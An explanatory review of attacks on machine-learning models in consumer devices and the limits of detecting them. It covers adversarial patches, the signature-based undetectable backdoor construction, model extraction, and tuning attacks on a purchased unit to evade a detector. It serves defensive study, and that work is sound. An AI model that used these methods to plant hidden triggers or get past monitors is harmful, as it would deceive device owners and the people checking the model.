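# Detecting attacks on machine-learning models in consumer devices, and testing those models: methods and limits

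## Machine-learning models inside consumer devices, and how they are attacked

Many phones, security cameras, smart speakers, wearables and household appliances run machine-learning models on their own chips. An embedded model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculations that turn an input (a picture, a spoken command, a pulse reading) into an answer. Engineers call one run of the model on one input an inference.

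Makers could run the same models on their own servers, and many do. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of models on phones, gives the usual reasons for running them on the device instead: private data stays there, answers come faster, and the feature works without a network connection. Running a model on the device also exposes it to people who want to copy it, alter it or feed it misleading inputs. Some engineers try to counter these attacks by building mechanisms that detect them while the model runs. Others validate that the model on the device is the intended one and behaves as intended. Penetration testers attack the product with the maker's permission to find and report its weaknesses.

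### One inference in a home security camera

The Wyze Cam is an inexpensive home camera that alerts its owner when a person comes into view. Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered the software of several Wyze cameras for the security company HiddenLayer so that they could attack the person detector. Their report, *AI'll Be Watching You*, describes the software in enough detail to follow a picture from the lens to the alert.

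The sensor delivers a video frame to the camera's main program. That program copies the frame, with a short header giving the time and image size, into memory that it shares with a second program, which runs the model. Preprocessing code then converts the frame to the form the model requires, normally by resizing it and rescaling the pixel values. One of the models that Tracey and colleagues decoded takes 448 by 256 pixels in three colour channels, or 344,064 numbers per frame.

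Phone apps usually store the model in a recognisable file, such as the .tflite format of Google's LiteRT software or the .mlmodel format of Apple's Core ML. Wyze's model was inside a program library, in a format specific to the chip supplier Ingenic. Software called a runtime loads the model, sets aside memory for intermediate results and carries out the calculations, passing the demanding ones to an accelerator if the device has one. An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, for running neural networks; phone makers often call theirs an NPU.

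The model outputs a list of boxes drawn around objects, each with a label and a confidence score. The Wyze model has five labels: person, vehicle, pet, package and face. The owner receives an alert about a person only if the score exceeds 0.5, so a visitor who scores 0.45 triggers no alert. The thresholds and label names are stored in two small configuration files outside the model. Someone who can edit those files can stop the alerts without changing the model's weights, and a check that covers only the model will not detect the edit.

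Google's Nest cameras work similarly. Grippi (2021), in *Ask a Techspert*, describes an object detector that runs on an accelerator inside the camera, taking in video frames and returning boxes around the objects it finds. According to The Irish Times' *Google unveils ‘smartest ever’ Nest cameras and doorbell*, the hardware can run its models up to 7.5 times per second. Face recognition also happens on the camera, and Google's *Learn how Nest cameras detect sound and motion* states that the faceprint, the numerical description of a face, never leaves it. The Nest engineer whom Grippi interviewed says that a camera may mistake a statue for a person or a picture on a T-shirt for a real event, and that it sometimes misses things. Detecting attacks therefore requires telling them apart from these ordinary mistakes.

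### Quantisation, and the room that a chip leaves

Models usually come out of training with weights in 32-bit floating-point form. To make them fit, engineers quantise them, which means that they store each weight as a small integer, usually of 8 bits. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives the rule for getting back from the integer to the number it stands for:

real value = (stored integer − zero point) × scale

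For weights, the zero point is always 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.731 rounds to the integer 37, which converts back to 0.74, an error of 0.009. The weight now takes one byte instead of four. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* that such rounding reduces accuracy only slightly.

Google warns that chips may deviate slightly from the specification, so that their results are not identical to the last bit, and declines to give hard guarantees. A tester can compare two copies of a model file byte for byte, but has to allow some tolerance when comparing their outputs on two different devices. A manipulation that changes the outputs by less than that tolerance could go undetected.

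Phones have enough memory to run extra checks, but most microcontrollers, the cheap single chips that run sensors and simple appliances, do not. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares a Samsung Galaxy S24, with 8 GB of memory and a 3.2 GHz clock, with three microcontroller boards that have 340 KB to 1 MB of memory and clocks of 120 to 216 MHz. The phone has more than 20,000 times the memory of the smallest board. Chips with far less memory are still in production. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a neural network running on one with 512 bytes of working memory and 16 KB of storage.

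Storage (flash memory) holds the program and the weights. Working memory holds the intermediate results while the model runs, and it tends to run out first. *Split CNN Inference on Networked Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that peak working-memory use is often the obstacle, even after engineers have compressed the weights. For one model on two microcontrollers, *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) gives working-memory figures of 254 KB and 215 KB. On a board with 340 KB, the larger figure would leave 86 KB for everything else, including any attack detection, such as a second neural network that judges the inputs or a log of recent queries. A single Wyze frame, at one byte per number, would fill the board's entire working memory. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) reports that a model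 that exceeds the available memory can fail without an error message, so a detector that uses too much memory could silently disable the model it protects.

### Why the maker loses control at the sale

When a company sells a device with a machine-learning model inside, the buyer holds the model file, and the company normally sees none of the queries. If the company ran the model on a server instead, it would keep the file, receive every query and be able to replace the model at any time.

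The buyer also has physical access to the circuit board. Huckelberry and colleagues describe the debugging connections, such as UART, JTAG and SWD, that engineers use to program and repair boards. If the maker leaves them open, a person with the right adapter can read the memory and sometimes write to it. They cite researchers who extracted memory this way from three Amazon products and from devices by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Makers can lock these connections and use secure boot, which allows a device to start only software that carries the maker's cryptographic signature. Many microcontrollers have both protections, but the maker has to switch them on.

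An attacker can get the model from a phone app without hardware tools, because the app package from the store contains the model and many developers ship it without any protection. The attacker doesn't need the victim's device either. Another unit of the same product usually contains the same model, and the attacker can buy one and study it for as long as necessary.

### Three positions for an attacker

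Huang and colleagues classify attackers by the part of this process they can access. An input-level attacker controls the model's input but does not alter the model or the device. A model-level attacker can read, copy or rewrite the model file. An execution-level attacker observes or disturbs the model as it runs, for example by reading memory after the runtime has decrypted the model, or by measuring the chip's power use.

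Some of these positions are easier for an attacker to reach than others. Huang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker controls the inputs on a phone, because the user normally chooses them. In their example of an app that screens for skin cancer, the patient takes the photograph, so a stranger who wanted a false diagnosis would have to get between the patient and the camera. They consider access to the model file more practical, since the attacker can install the app on their own phone. Access to the running process is also practical on the attacker's own phone, but much harder on someone else's.

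Their argument concerns phones and does not apply to a doorstep camera, which anyone can walk in front of. McAdory (2025), in *Assistant professor in CSSE exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras*, reports that a team at Auburn University blinded smart doorbells with cheap laser pointers. The light bounces around inside the lens and distorts the picture. At higher intensity, the doorbells neither detected nor recorded anything, and they sent the owner no warning. The report is a university news item that gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that uses invisible infrared light and less than US$50 of equipment, though its experiments concern traffic signs, not household products. Visitors have similar access to microphones in a living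 room.

Attackers can also combine positions. A burglar with some technical skill might buy the same camera as the victim, extract its model, compute a pattern that defeats it, and wear the pattern to the victim's door. Huang and colleagues cite a method called Smart App Attack that uses a weaker version of this idea. Many app developers adapt a public model, so an attacker can work on the public original. The attack succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. Huang and colleagues caution that having the model does not guarantee success, because the attacker still has to deliver the altered input through the real lens or microphone.

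### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong answer. One example would be a printed patch that keeps a home camera from reporting the person carrying it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* lists person detection and face recognition among the tasks that researchers have successfully attacked with such patches.

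A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. With DeepPayload, a technique described in Huang and colleagues' survey, an attacker takes apart the compiled model of a phone app, inserts a branch that responds to the trigger, and reassembles the model. Model tampering is the wider category of changing a model's weights or structure after the maker has released it. A method called TYPHON, for example, rewrites selected weights in a phone app's model without affecting its performance on ordinary inputs. DeepPayload is both tampering and a backdoor, but a backdoor can also enter before release, through manipulated training data or during quantisation. The file on the device is then identical to the one the maker released, so comparing the two will not reveal the backdoor.

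Energy-draining attacks make a model use more energy while its answers stay correct. Some accelerators save energy by skipping calculations in which a value is zero, and an attacker who adds manipulated examples to the training data can produce a model with fewer zeros, so that fewer calculations are skipped. The manipulated data may have no effect on a chip that doesn't skip these calculations. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 energy-draining attack with a battery drain of 25 per cent on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a phone processor.

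Model extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model, for example by reading a smart speaker's speech model out of its memory. In a separate *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain the possible routes through a story about a health app. The attacker downloads and unpacks the app, but the developer has encrypted the model. She runs the app on her phone and tries to copy the decrypted model from memory, but the developer has confined it to a protected area of the processor. She records the traffic between that area and the rest of the chip, but the developer has scrambled it. Finally, she sends the model many inputs and trains an imitation on the answers, and the developer responds by making the answers subtly misleading. All four attempts take place on the attacker's own phone, so if the app contained a detector, she could try to remove it or cut off its reports.

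Huckelberry and colleagues rated attacks on microcontrollers with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale with a maximum of 10. Adversarial examples, backdoors and model extraction each received 4.2, a medium score, because the raters assumed that the attacker needs physical access and that the attacks are highly complex. Attacks on the model-update mechanism received 7.5 because they can be carried out over a nearby network. The score for adversarial examples depends heavily on the assumption of physical access, which is wrong for any device whose camera faces the street.

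### What detection, validation and penetration testing each establish

Detection means determining whether an attack is happening now. An input detector checks a single input or the model's response to it. A query monitor searches many successive inputs for a pattern, such as the long series of questions in the last step of the health-app story. Side-channel monitors use physical or hardware signals, such as power use, rather than the model's data.

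All of these detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alarm over a harmless input, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. These errors are distinct from those of the model being guarded, which can make mistakes when nobody is attacking it, such as reporting a statue as a person. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, needs to be very low on a device that runs constantly. A camera running 7.5 inferences per second would perform 648,000 in a day, and a detector that wrongly flagged one in ten thousand would raise about 65 false alarms.

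Validation checks whether the model is the intended one and whether it behaves as it should. An integrity check compares the stored or running model with the one the maker released, usually by means of a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. In behavioural validation, testers run the model on chosen inputs and examine its outputs. The two checks can give different results, since a model that acquired a backdoor during training passes every integrity check but may fail behavioural validation.

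An integrity check also needs to run where the attacker cannot falsify the result. Many phone processors provide a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area isolated by hardware that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. From there a device can perform attestation, which means sending a remote party a signed statement about the software and model it holds. Huang and colleagues describe a design called Offline Model Guard, in which the TEE proves its identity through attestation before it receives the encrypted model and decrypts it inside. But Huckelberry and colleagues point out that TrustZone, the TEE of the chip designer Arm, does not encrypt the data it holds, so someone who taps the memory lines can read it. They also note that Arm's smallest microcontroller designs lack TrustZone.

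Penetration testing tests what a skilled attacker can achieve against the whole product, using any combination of routes. A tester who finds the Wyze thresholds in an editable file, for example, does not need to defeat the model. The result applies only to one product and one software version, and it depends on the testers' time and skill, so a better team may succeed where they failed.

Research has covered these tasks unevenly. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 61 studies of on-device inference from 2019 to 2025, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did, and half of those dealt with model theft. The search was limited to papers that mention on-device inference or a similar term, and its search words for defences did not include "detection". It would therefore have missed most studies that test detectors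 on standard image collections without a device.

Some home devices also use machine learning as a security tool, such as a router that runs a model to spot suspicious network traffic. All the work described above is instead about protecting the model itself. The two literatures share much of their vocabulary, and searches for one turn up the other. Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers between 2015 and 2023. Only 9 concerned security, and many of those used small models to protect something else.

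## What mathematical arguments say about the limits of detection

A proof or simple arithmetic can establish some limits on detection without device tests. These limits hold only under certain assumptions, which consumer devices often meet only in part.

### Detecting altered inputs and classifying them

A detector of adversarial examples can refuse to answer when an input seems suspicious, while a classifier has to recover the right label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that this makes detection easier by less than it appears. Given a detector that withstands every alteration up to some size ε, he constructs a classifier that withstands every alteration up to ε/2.

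The proof requires a measure of distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any pixel value. Tramèr's detector either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an ordinary picture if it labels that picture correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects the version or labels it correctly. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

Suppose that a home camera has such a detector for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker takes a picture of a visitor and changes each value by at most 4 levels. Tramèr's classifier handles the altered picture in two steps:

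1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within 4 levels for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within 4 levels of the altered one and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different accepted picture, but that picture is also within 4 levels of the altered one, so it is at most 8 levels from the original. The detector is robust up to 8 levels, so the label it gives that picture is correct. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

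This classifier would have to search too many pictures to run on a camera. A frame for the Wyze model described above contains 344,064 numbers, so up to 9^344,064 pictures lie within 4 levels of it, a number with about 328,000 digits. Some searches are more efficient than checking every picture, but Tramèr considers the problem intractable for a deep neural network. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out an efficient, robust detector, even if nobody ever builds an equally efficient classifier.

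The theorem still casts doubt on strong claims for detectors, because robust classifiers don't seem to be limited by computing power. Existing training methods already reach 100 per cent accuracy under attack on the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but do much worse on new pictures. This suggests that they lack data, and Tramèr's construction needs no extra data. A very good detector would therefore imply an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification.

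Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. One detector was claimed to be 75 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, while the best classifier was only 30 per cent accurate against alterations half as large. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not against adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already bypassed ten detectors in experiments. Results for defences with a mathematical guarantee fit the theorem closely. The best guaranteed accuracy was 39 per cent for a classifier against alterations of 4 levels and 37 per cent for a detector against alterations of 8.

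The theorem does not cover printed patches, which matter most for a doorstep camera. The proof uses the triangle inequality to add two distances, but the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not satisfy that inequality. The theorem also does not cover query monitors, because the detector in the proof evaluates each input separately.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

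A device maker that buys a model from a supplier has to trust whoever trained it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest supplier can sometimes add a backdoor that no feasible test will reveal.

The paper's most general construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The supplier takes an ordinary classifier and adds a routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, then checks whether the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the original classifier decides. When the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer. In the paper's example,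 a bank uses the model to decide on loans. The supplier could charge applicants to learn how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

In the black-box case, a tester can submit inputs and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. To expose the backdoor, the tester has to find an input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. Every such input contains a valid signature, so the tester would have to forge one. The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. Under these assumptions, the method works for any classifier, and a person who sees some triggering inputs still cannot make new ones.

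Someone who can read the weights has a better chance of detecting the attack, because the construction does not try to hide the checking routine. An engineer who took the model apart, as Tracey and colleagues did with Wyze's, might recognise the routine, although Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a small neural network can do the checking and think that some versions could be hard to spot. The proof also assumes that the attacker can set the digital input exactly. With a camera, the signature would have to survive the lens and the sensor noise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile, but they did not test this on a device.

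In the white-box case, the tester has the complete model and the training data, but the proof covers much simpler models, with a single hidden layer of random weights. The supplier trains the model honestly and manipulates only the random numbers, hiding a secret pattern in them. In one version, distinguishing these from honest random numbers would require solving lattice problems, the basis of much of the cryptography intended to resist quantum computers. Another version relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Both triggers are easy to steal because the supplier adds the same secret vector to every input, so a single triggering input can reveal it.

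Phones and cameras typically run models with many trained layers, which these white-box proofs do not reach. Later authors have extended them, at a price:

- Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, allow any training method, provided that the trainer then scrambles the model with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. The technique remains far from practical, and an honest model would have to contain the same scrambling.
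- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks and testers with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Their backdoor makes two very different inputs give almost the same output, which is a narrower power than choosing the answer.
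- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a proof for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, but the tester in that proof has to tell the backdoored model from a version of the clean one with random noise added to its weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. An attacker without the secret can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the supplier can with the secret, so the backdoor gives the supplier no real advantage.

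The white-box question is still open for commonly used deep networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks but notes that a full proof is missing. A proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. The established theorems mean that no efficient scanner can certify every model as clean. A practical scanner may still find the backdoors that real attackers use, since most of these backdoors do not use cryptography.

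### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers with wraparound, like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. A user can compute x + y safely by choosing a random number u, using the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then using it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each request looks random, so all three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

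The same idea works on a suspect model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule, for example if they are close to a linear function of the input. The defender can then estimate the correct answer to a suspicious input without relying on the model's own answer to it. The defender draws two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, each of which looks ordinary on its own, and extends the line through the model's answers to those two inputs. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of occasional malicious answers. The method needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input.

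In the basic version, for linear functions, the guaranteed limit on error is larger than the model's ordinary error by a factor proportional to the number of values in the input. This might be tolerable for a model that turns a handful of sensor readings into one number. It is far too large for a camera frame, and whether a picture contains a person is also far from a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have other methods for polynomials and for rules such as small decision trees. All these methods work only if the attacker controls the model but not the true relation between inputs and answers, and if that relation belongs to one of these simple families.

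Some familiar remedies offer limited protection. A maker could retrain the model a little to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a supplier can rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged. Averaging the model's answers over randomly disturbed copies of an input neutralises a trigger smaller than the disturbance, but a supplier who knows the size of the disturbance can plan a larger trigger. A stronger disturbance also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. The maker could also demand proof that the supplier trained the model correctly, using random numbers that the maker chose. That would suit a supplier who provides only computing power, but not one whose expertise the maker is paying for.

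*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines how hard it is to defend against backdoors when the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defending is exactly as hard as learning the task from scratch. With realistic limits on computing power, defending is easier than learning, but it is impossible for families of models rich enough to support obfuscation. Whether defence is possible therefore depends on the kind of model as well as the defender's skill.

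### Preparing an attack on another unit

The next argument is informal and needs no cryptography. It assumes that an attacker can buy a device that runs the same model as the victim's, do anything with it, including disconnecting it or deleting its monitor, and use it to prepare an attack that also works on the victim's device. If all three assumptions are true, no monitor on the victim's device can observe the preparation.

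This largely defeats a query monitor on the victim's device. Computing an adversarial pattern may take thousands of trial inputs. The monitor could detect that series if it received it, but it receives only the finished pattern. With model extraction, the monitor may have nothing to observe.

The finished input still has to reach the victim's camera or microphone, where an input detector can check it. But if the unit the attacker bought contains the same detector, the attacker can test inputs on it until one both fools the model and evades the detector. A detector is therefore much less useful if its designers tested it only against attackers who don't know about it.

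The argument weakens if every unit has a different model, or a detector with its own secret settings, because the attacker then tests attacks on a unit that differs from the target. Small differences may not be enough, though, because adversarial examples often work on models other than the one they were made for. The Smart App Attack mentioned earlier relied on this.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study a formal version of this problem in which the defender publishes a model and a detection rule but keeps private a string that the rule uses. They prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of two things: an attack that fools every defender that has much less computing power than the attacker, or a defence that withstands every attacker that has much less computing power than the defender. "Much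 less" means roughly the square root of the other side's computing power. The first possibility is the worrying one for a microcontroller, because its attacker can rent servers. The proof doesn't determine which possibility applies to a task such as person detection, and its guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack makes defenders answer about 21 per cent of its inputs wrongly while changing their alarm rate by about 2 percentage points at most.

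The argument also fails if the attack depends on the victim's own data. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face stores a description of that face, which a newly bought phone lacks. The attacker needs photographs of the owner, or has to try candidate inputs on the victim's phone, where a monitor can count the attempts. The same applies to someone who wants to copy a keyboard model adapted to one person's typing. If part of the model runs on the maker's server, the maker also receives the queries from the attacker's unit.

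### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it classifies nearly every input correctly. A camera that runs 10 inferences a second, each on one frame, processes 864,000 frames a day. Suppose 10 of those frames are attacks, and the detector catches 99 per cent of attack frames and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It would raise an average of 9.9 real alarms and about 864 false ones a day, so about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

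Catching every attack frame would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, about 10 per cent of the alarms are real, and at 0.001 per cent, about 53 per cent are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusions into computer systems and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve. The example also favours the detector by assuming an attack every day. With one such attack a year, about 0.003 per cent of the alarms would be real.

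A camera could wait for three suspicious frames in a row before alerting its owner. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies that wait before responding. If false positives were independent of each other, three in a row would occur about once in three years, while an attack lasting ten frames would almost certainly trigger the alarm.

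But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a statue that causes a false positive in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Suppose the camera still has 864 false positives a day, but each has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The false positives then form about 86 runs averaging ten frames. About 81 per cent of the runs last at least three frames, so the owner gets about 70 false alarms a day instead of 864. With one real attack that day, about 1.4 per cent of the alarms are real, which is hardly better than before.

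Combining alarms therefore reduces their number, but it makes each one more likely to indicate a real attack only if false positives end sooner than attacks do, or if the device can compare signals that fail for different reasons. A burglar who stands in view for 30 seconds gives the detector 300 frames to combine. A hidden voice command may be over after a single inference, so a rule that waits for three would miss it.

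### Tests in which nothing goes wrong

If a detector catches all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

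The same rule shows how much testing a low false-positive rate requires. For half of the alarms in the camera example to be real, the detector may wrongly flag only about one harmless frame in 87,000. Even if the detector raises no false alarms during the test, the tester needs about 260,000 independent harmless frames to support that figure. The camera records that many in a little over seven hours, but those frames are far from independent, so the tester would need footage from many homes, seasons and times of day.

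Besides being independent, the trials have to resemble the inputs that the device will receive later, and an attacker chooses inputs because they are unusual. A million ordinary inputs without an error would put the error rate on ordinary inputs below about three in a million. A model with the signature backdoor could pass that test just as easily, and its supplier could still make it fail at will.

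## Dataset experiments on detecting manipulated inputs and suspicious queries

The proofs described above do not rule out an input detector that works well enough in practice. Researchers have proposed many such detectors and tested most of them on standard picture collections rather than on consumer devices. Three collections are common: MNIST, with 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels; and ImageNet, with more than a million larger photographs and 1,000 possible labels. Detectors usually do best on MNIST, whose pictures least resemble what a home camera records.

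### Comparing answers before and after simplifying the input

An alteration computed to fool a model is often fragile. If software rounds the colours of a picture or blurs it slightly, a person in it remains recognisable, but the alteration may stop working. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a detector. For every picture, it takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the picture and keep the answer as a list of probabilities, one for each label.
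2. Make simplified copies, for example by reducing each colour value from 256 levels to 32, or by replacing each pixel with the median of a two-by-two block.
3. Run the same model on each copy.
4. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original ones. The sum is 0 if the answers are identical and 2 if they disagree completely.
5. Raise an alarm if the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

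Xu and colleagues set the threshold with harmless pictures alone, at a level that no more than 5 per cent of them exceeded. For ImageNet photographs this was about 1.21. Suppose that a doorbell uses the same threshold and its model has three labels:

| Picture | Version | Person | Pet | Package | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visitor | original | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | |
| | simplified | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
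| Visitor, altered to fool the model | original | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 | |
| | simplified | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.52 |
| Visitor, altered to fool the model and the detector | original | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | |
| | simplified | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The ordinary visitor scores 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08 and passes. The first altered picture scores 1.52 and raises an alarm. The model also reports a pet for the last picture, but it does so both before and after simplification, so the score stays below the threshold.

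A threshold of 1.21 allows large changes in the model's output. If simplification moved half of the probability from pet to person, the label could change and the score would be only 1.0. Xu and colleagues needed a threshold this high because simplification also changes the model's output on harmless photographs. Simplification barely changes digits, so they could use 0.0029 for MNIST.

They tested the detector against up to eleven attacks per collection, none of which took the detector into account. It caught 98 per cent of the successful attacks on digits, 85 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 86 per cent on ImageNet, while wrongly flagging 4.0, 4.9 and 8.3 per cent of the harmless pictures respectively. On the camera in the earlier example, which processes 864,000 frames a day, a false-positive rate of 8.3 per cent would mean about 72,000 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold cut the false-positive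 rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28 per cent, but the detector then caught only 62 per cent of the successful attacks. At that false-positive rate, the camera would still raise about 11,000 false alarms a day.

The detection rates are also averages over attacks, so an attacker can choose a method that the detector catches less often. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest, takes a single step and needs about 0.02 seconds per photograph. The detector caught 43 per cent of this method's successful attacks on ImageNet and 21 per cent on CIFAR-10, though each figure rests on only about 50 pictures. Xu and colleagues suspect that their filters suit small alterations, and this method makes larger ones than the newer attacks do.

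### Rebuilding the input

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, on normal pictures only. They expected it to copy normal pictures well and unusual ones badly. If the difference between a picture and its copy, called the reconstruction error, exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the picture. Training requires no examples of attacks, so in principle the detector isn't tied to one kind of attack.

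Some altered pictures are so close to normal that the autoencoder copies them accurately. MagNet therefore includes a second check, which compares the classifier's output for the picture with its output for the copy. This works like feature squeezing with a learned filter instead of a fixed one. If neither check rejects the picture, MagNet uses the classifier's output for the copy, because copying may have removed a small alteration.

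When the attacker did not know the defence, MagNet gave a correct label or a justified rejection for more than 99 per cent of the altered digits from nine out of ten attacks. Xu and colleagues, who developed feature squeezing, compared it with MagNet at equal false-positive rates. MagNet caught 96 per cent of successful attacks on digits, against 79 per cent for feature squeezing, but on the photographs in CIFAR-10 it caught 50 per cent, against 62 per cent for feature squeezing. The comparison is not neutral, because Xu and colleagues were testing their own method with their own models and attack pictures, but it shows that a detector that does better on digits may not do better on photographs.

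### Measuring how unusual the activations are

A third approach looks inside the model. Each layer of a neural network computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and an altered picture may produce an unusual combination of them even when the final answer looks confident. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training pictures through the finished model and record the average activations for each label, together with a matrix that describes how the activations normally vary around those averages. For a new input they compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

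distance² = (a − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − m)

Here a is the list of activations for the input, m is the nearest average and S is the covariance matrix. If the activations vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by its normal spread, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose two activations each differ from the average by 1 and have normal spreads of 0.5 and 10. The squared distance is 2² + 0.1² = 4.01, almost all of it from the activation that normally varies little. The matrix also accounts for activations that tend to rise and fall together.

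Lee and colleagues repeat the calculation for several layers and add up the distances, giving more weight to the layers that distinguish attacks best. They learn the weights from examples of attacks. The detector can also shift the input slightly towards the nearest average and measure the distance again, which tends to separate normal from abnormal inputs more clearly.

Lee and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 50 per cent. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against four standard attacks ranged from 91.6 to 99.9 per cent. When they learned the detector's weights from the fast gradient sign method alone, the AUROC against a more refined attack called DeepFool fell from 91.6 to 78.1 per cent, and on images of house numbers it fell from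 95.7 to 72.2 per cent. The detector's performance therefore depends to some extent on which attacks it was trained on.

An AUROC also summarises performance across all possible thresholds, including ones with far too many false alarms for a product. The paper's introduction gives 95.8 per cent as the share of a strong attack's pictures that the detector catches while accepting 95 per cent of normal ones, but the results section gives the same number as an AUROC. A detector with an AUROC of 95.8 per cent can catch considerably fewer attacks than that when it accepts 95 per cent of normal pictures.

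### What the detectors would cost on a small chip

None of these experiments measured a microcontroller, but the published designs allow a rough estimate.

| Detector | Extra data | Extra work per input | Feasible on a microcontroller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Copy of the input; no new weights | Two or three more model runs in the best versions | For small inputs, if slower answers are acceptable |
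| MagNet | A few hundred weights for digits; copy of the input; autoencoder's intermediate results | One autoencoder run, plus one more model run for the second check | For small inputs |
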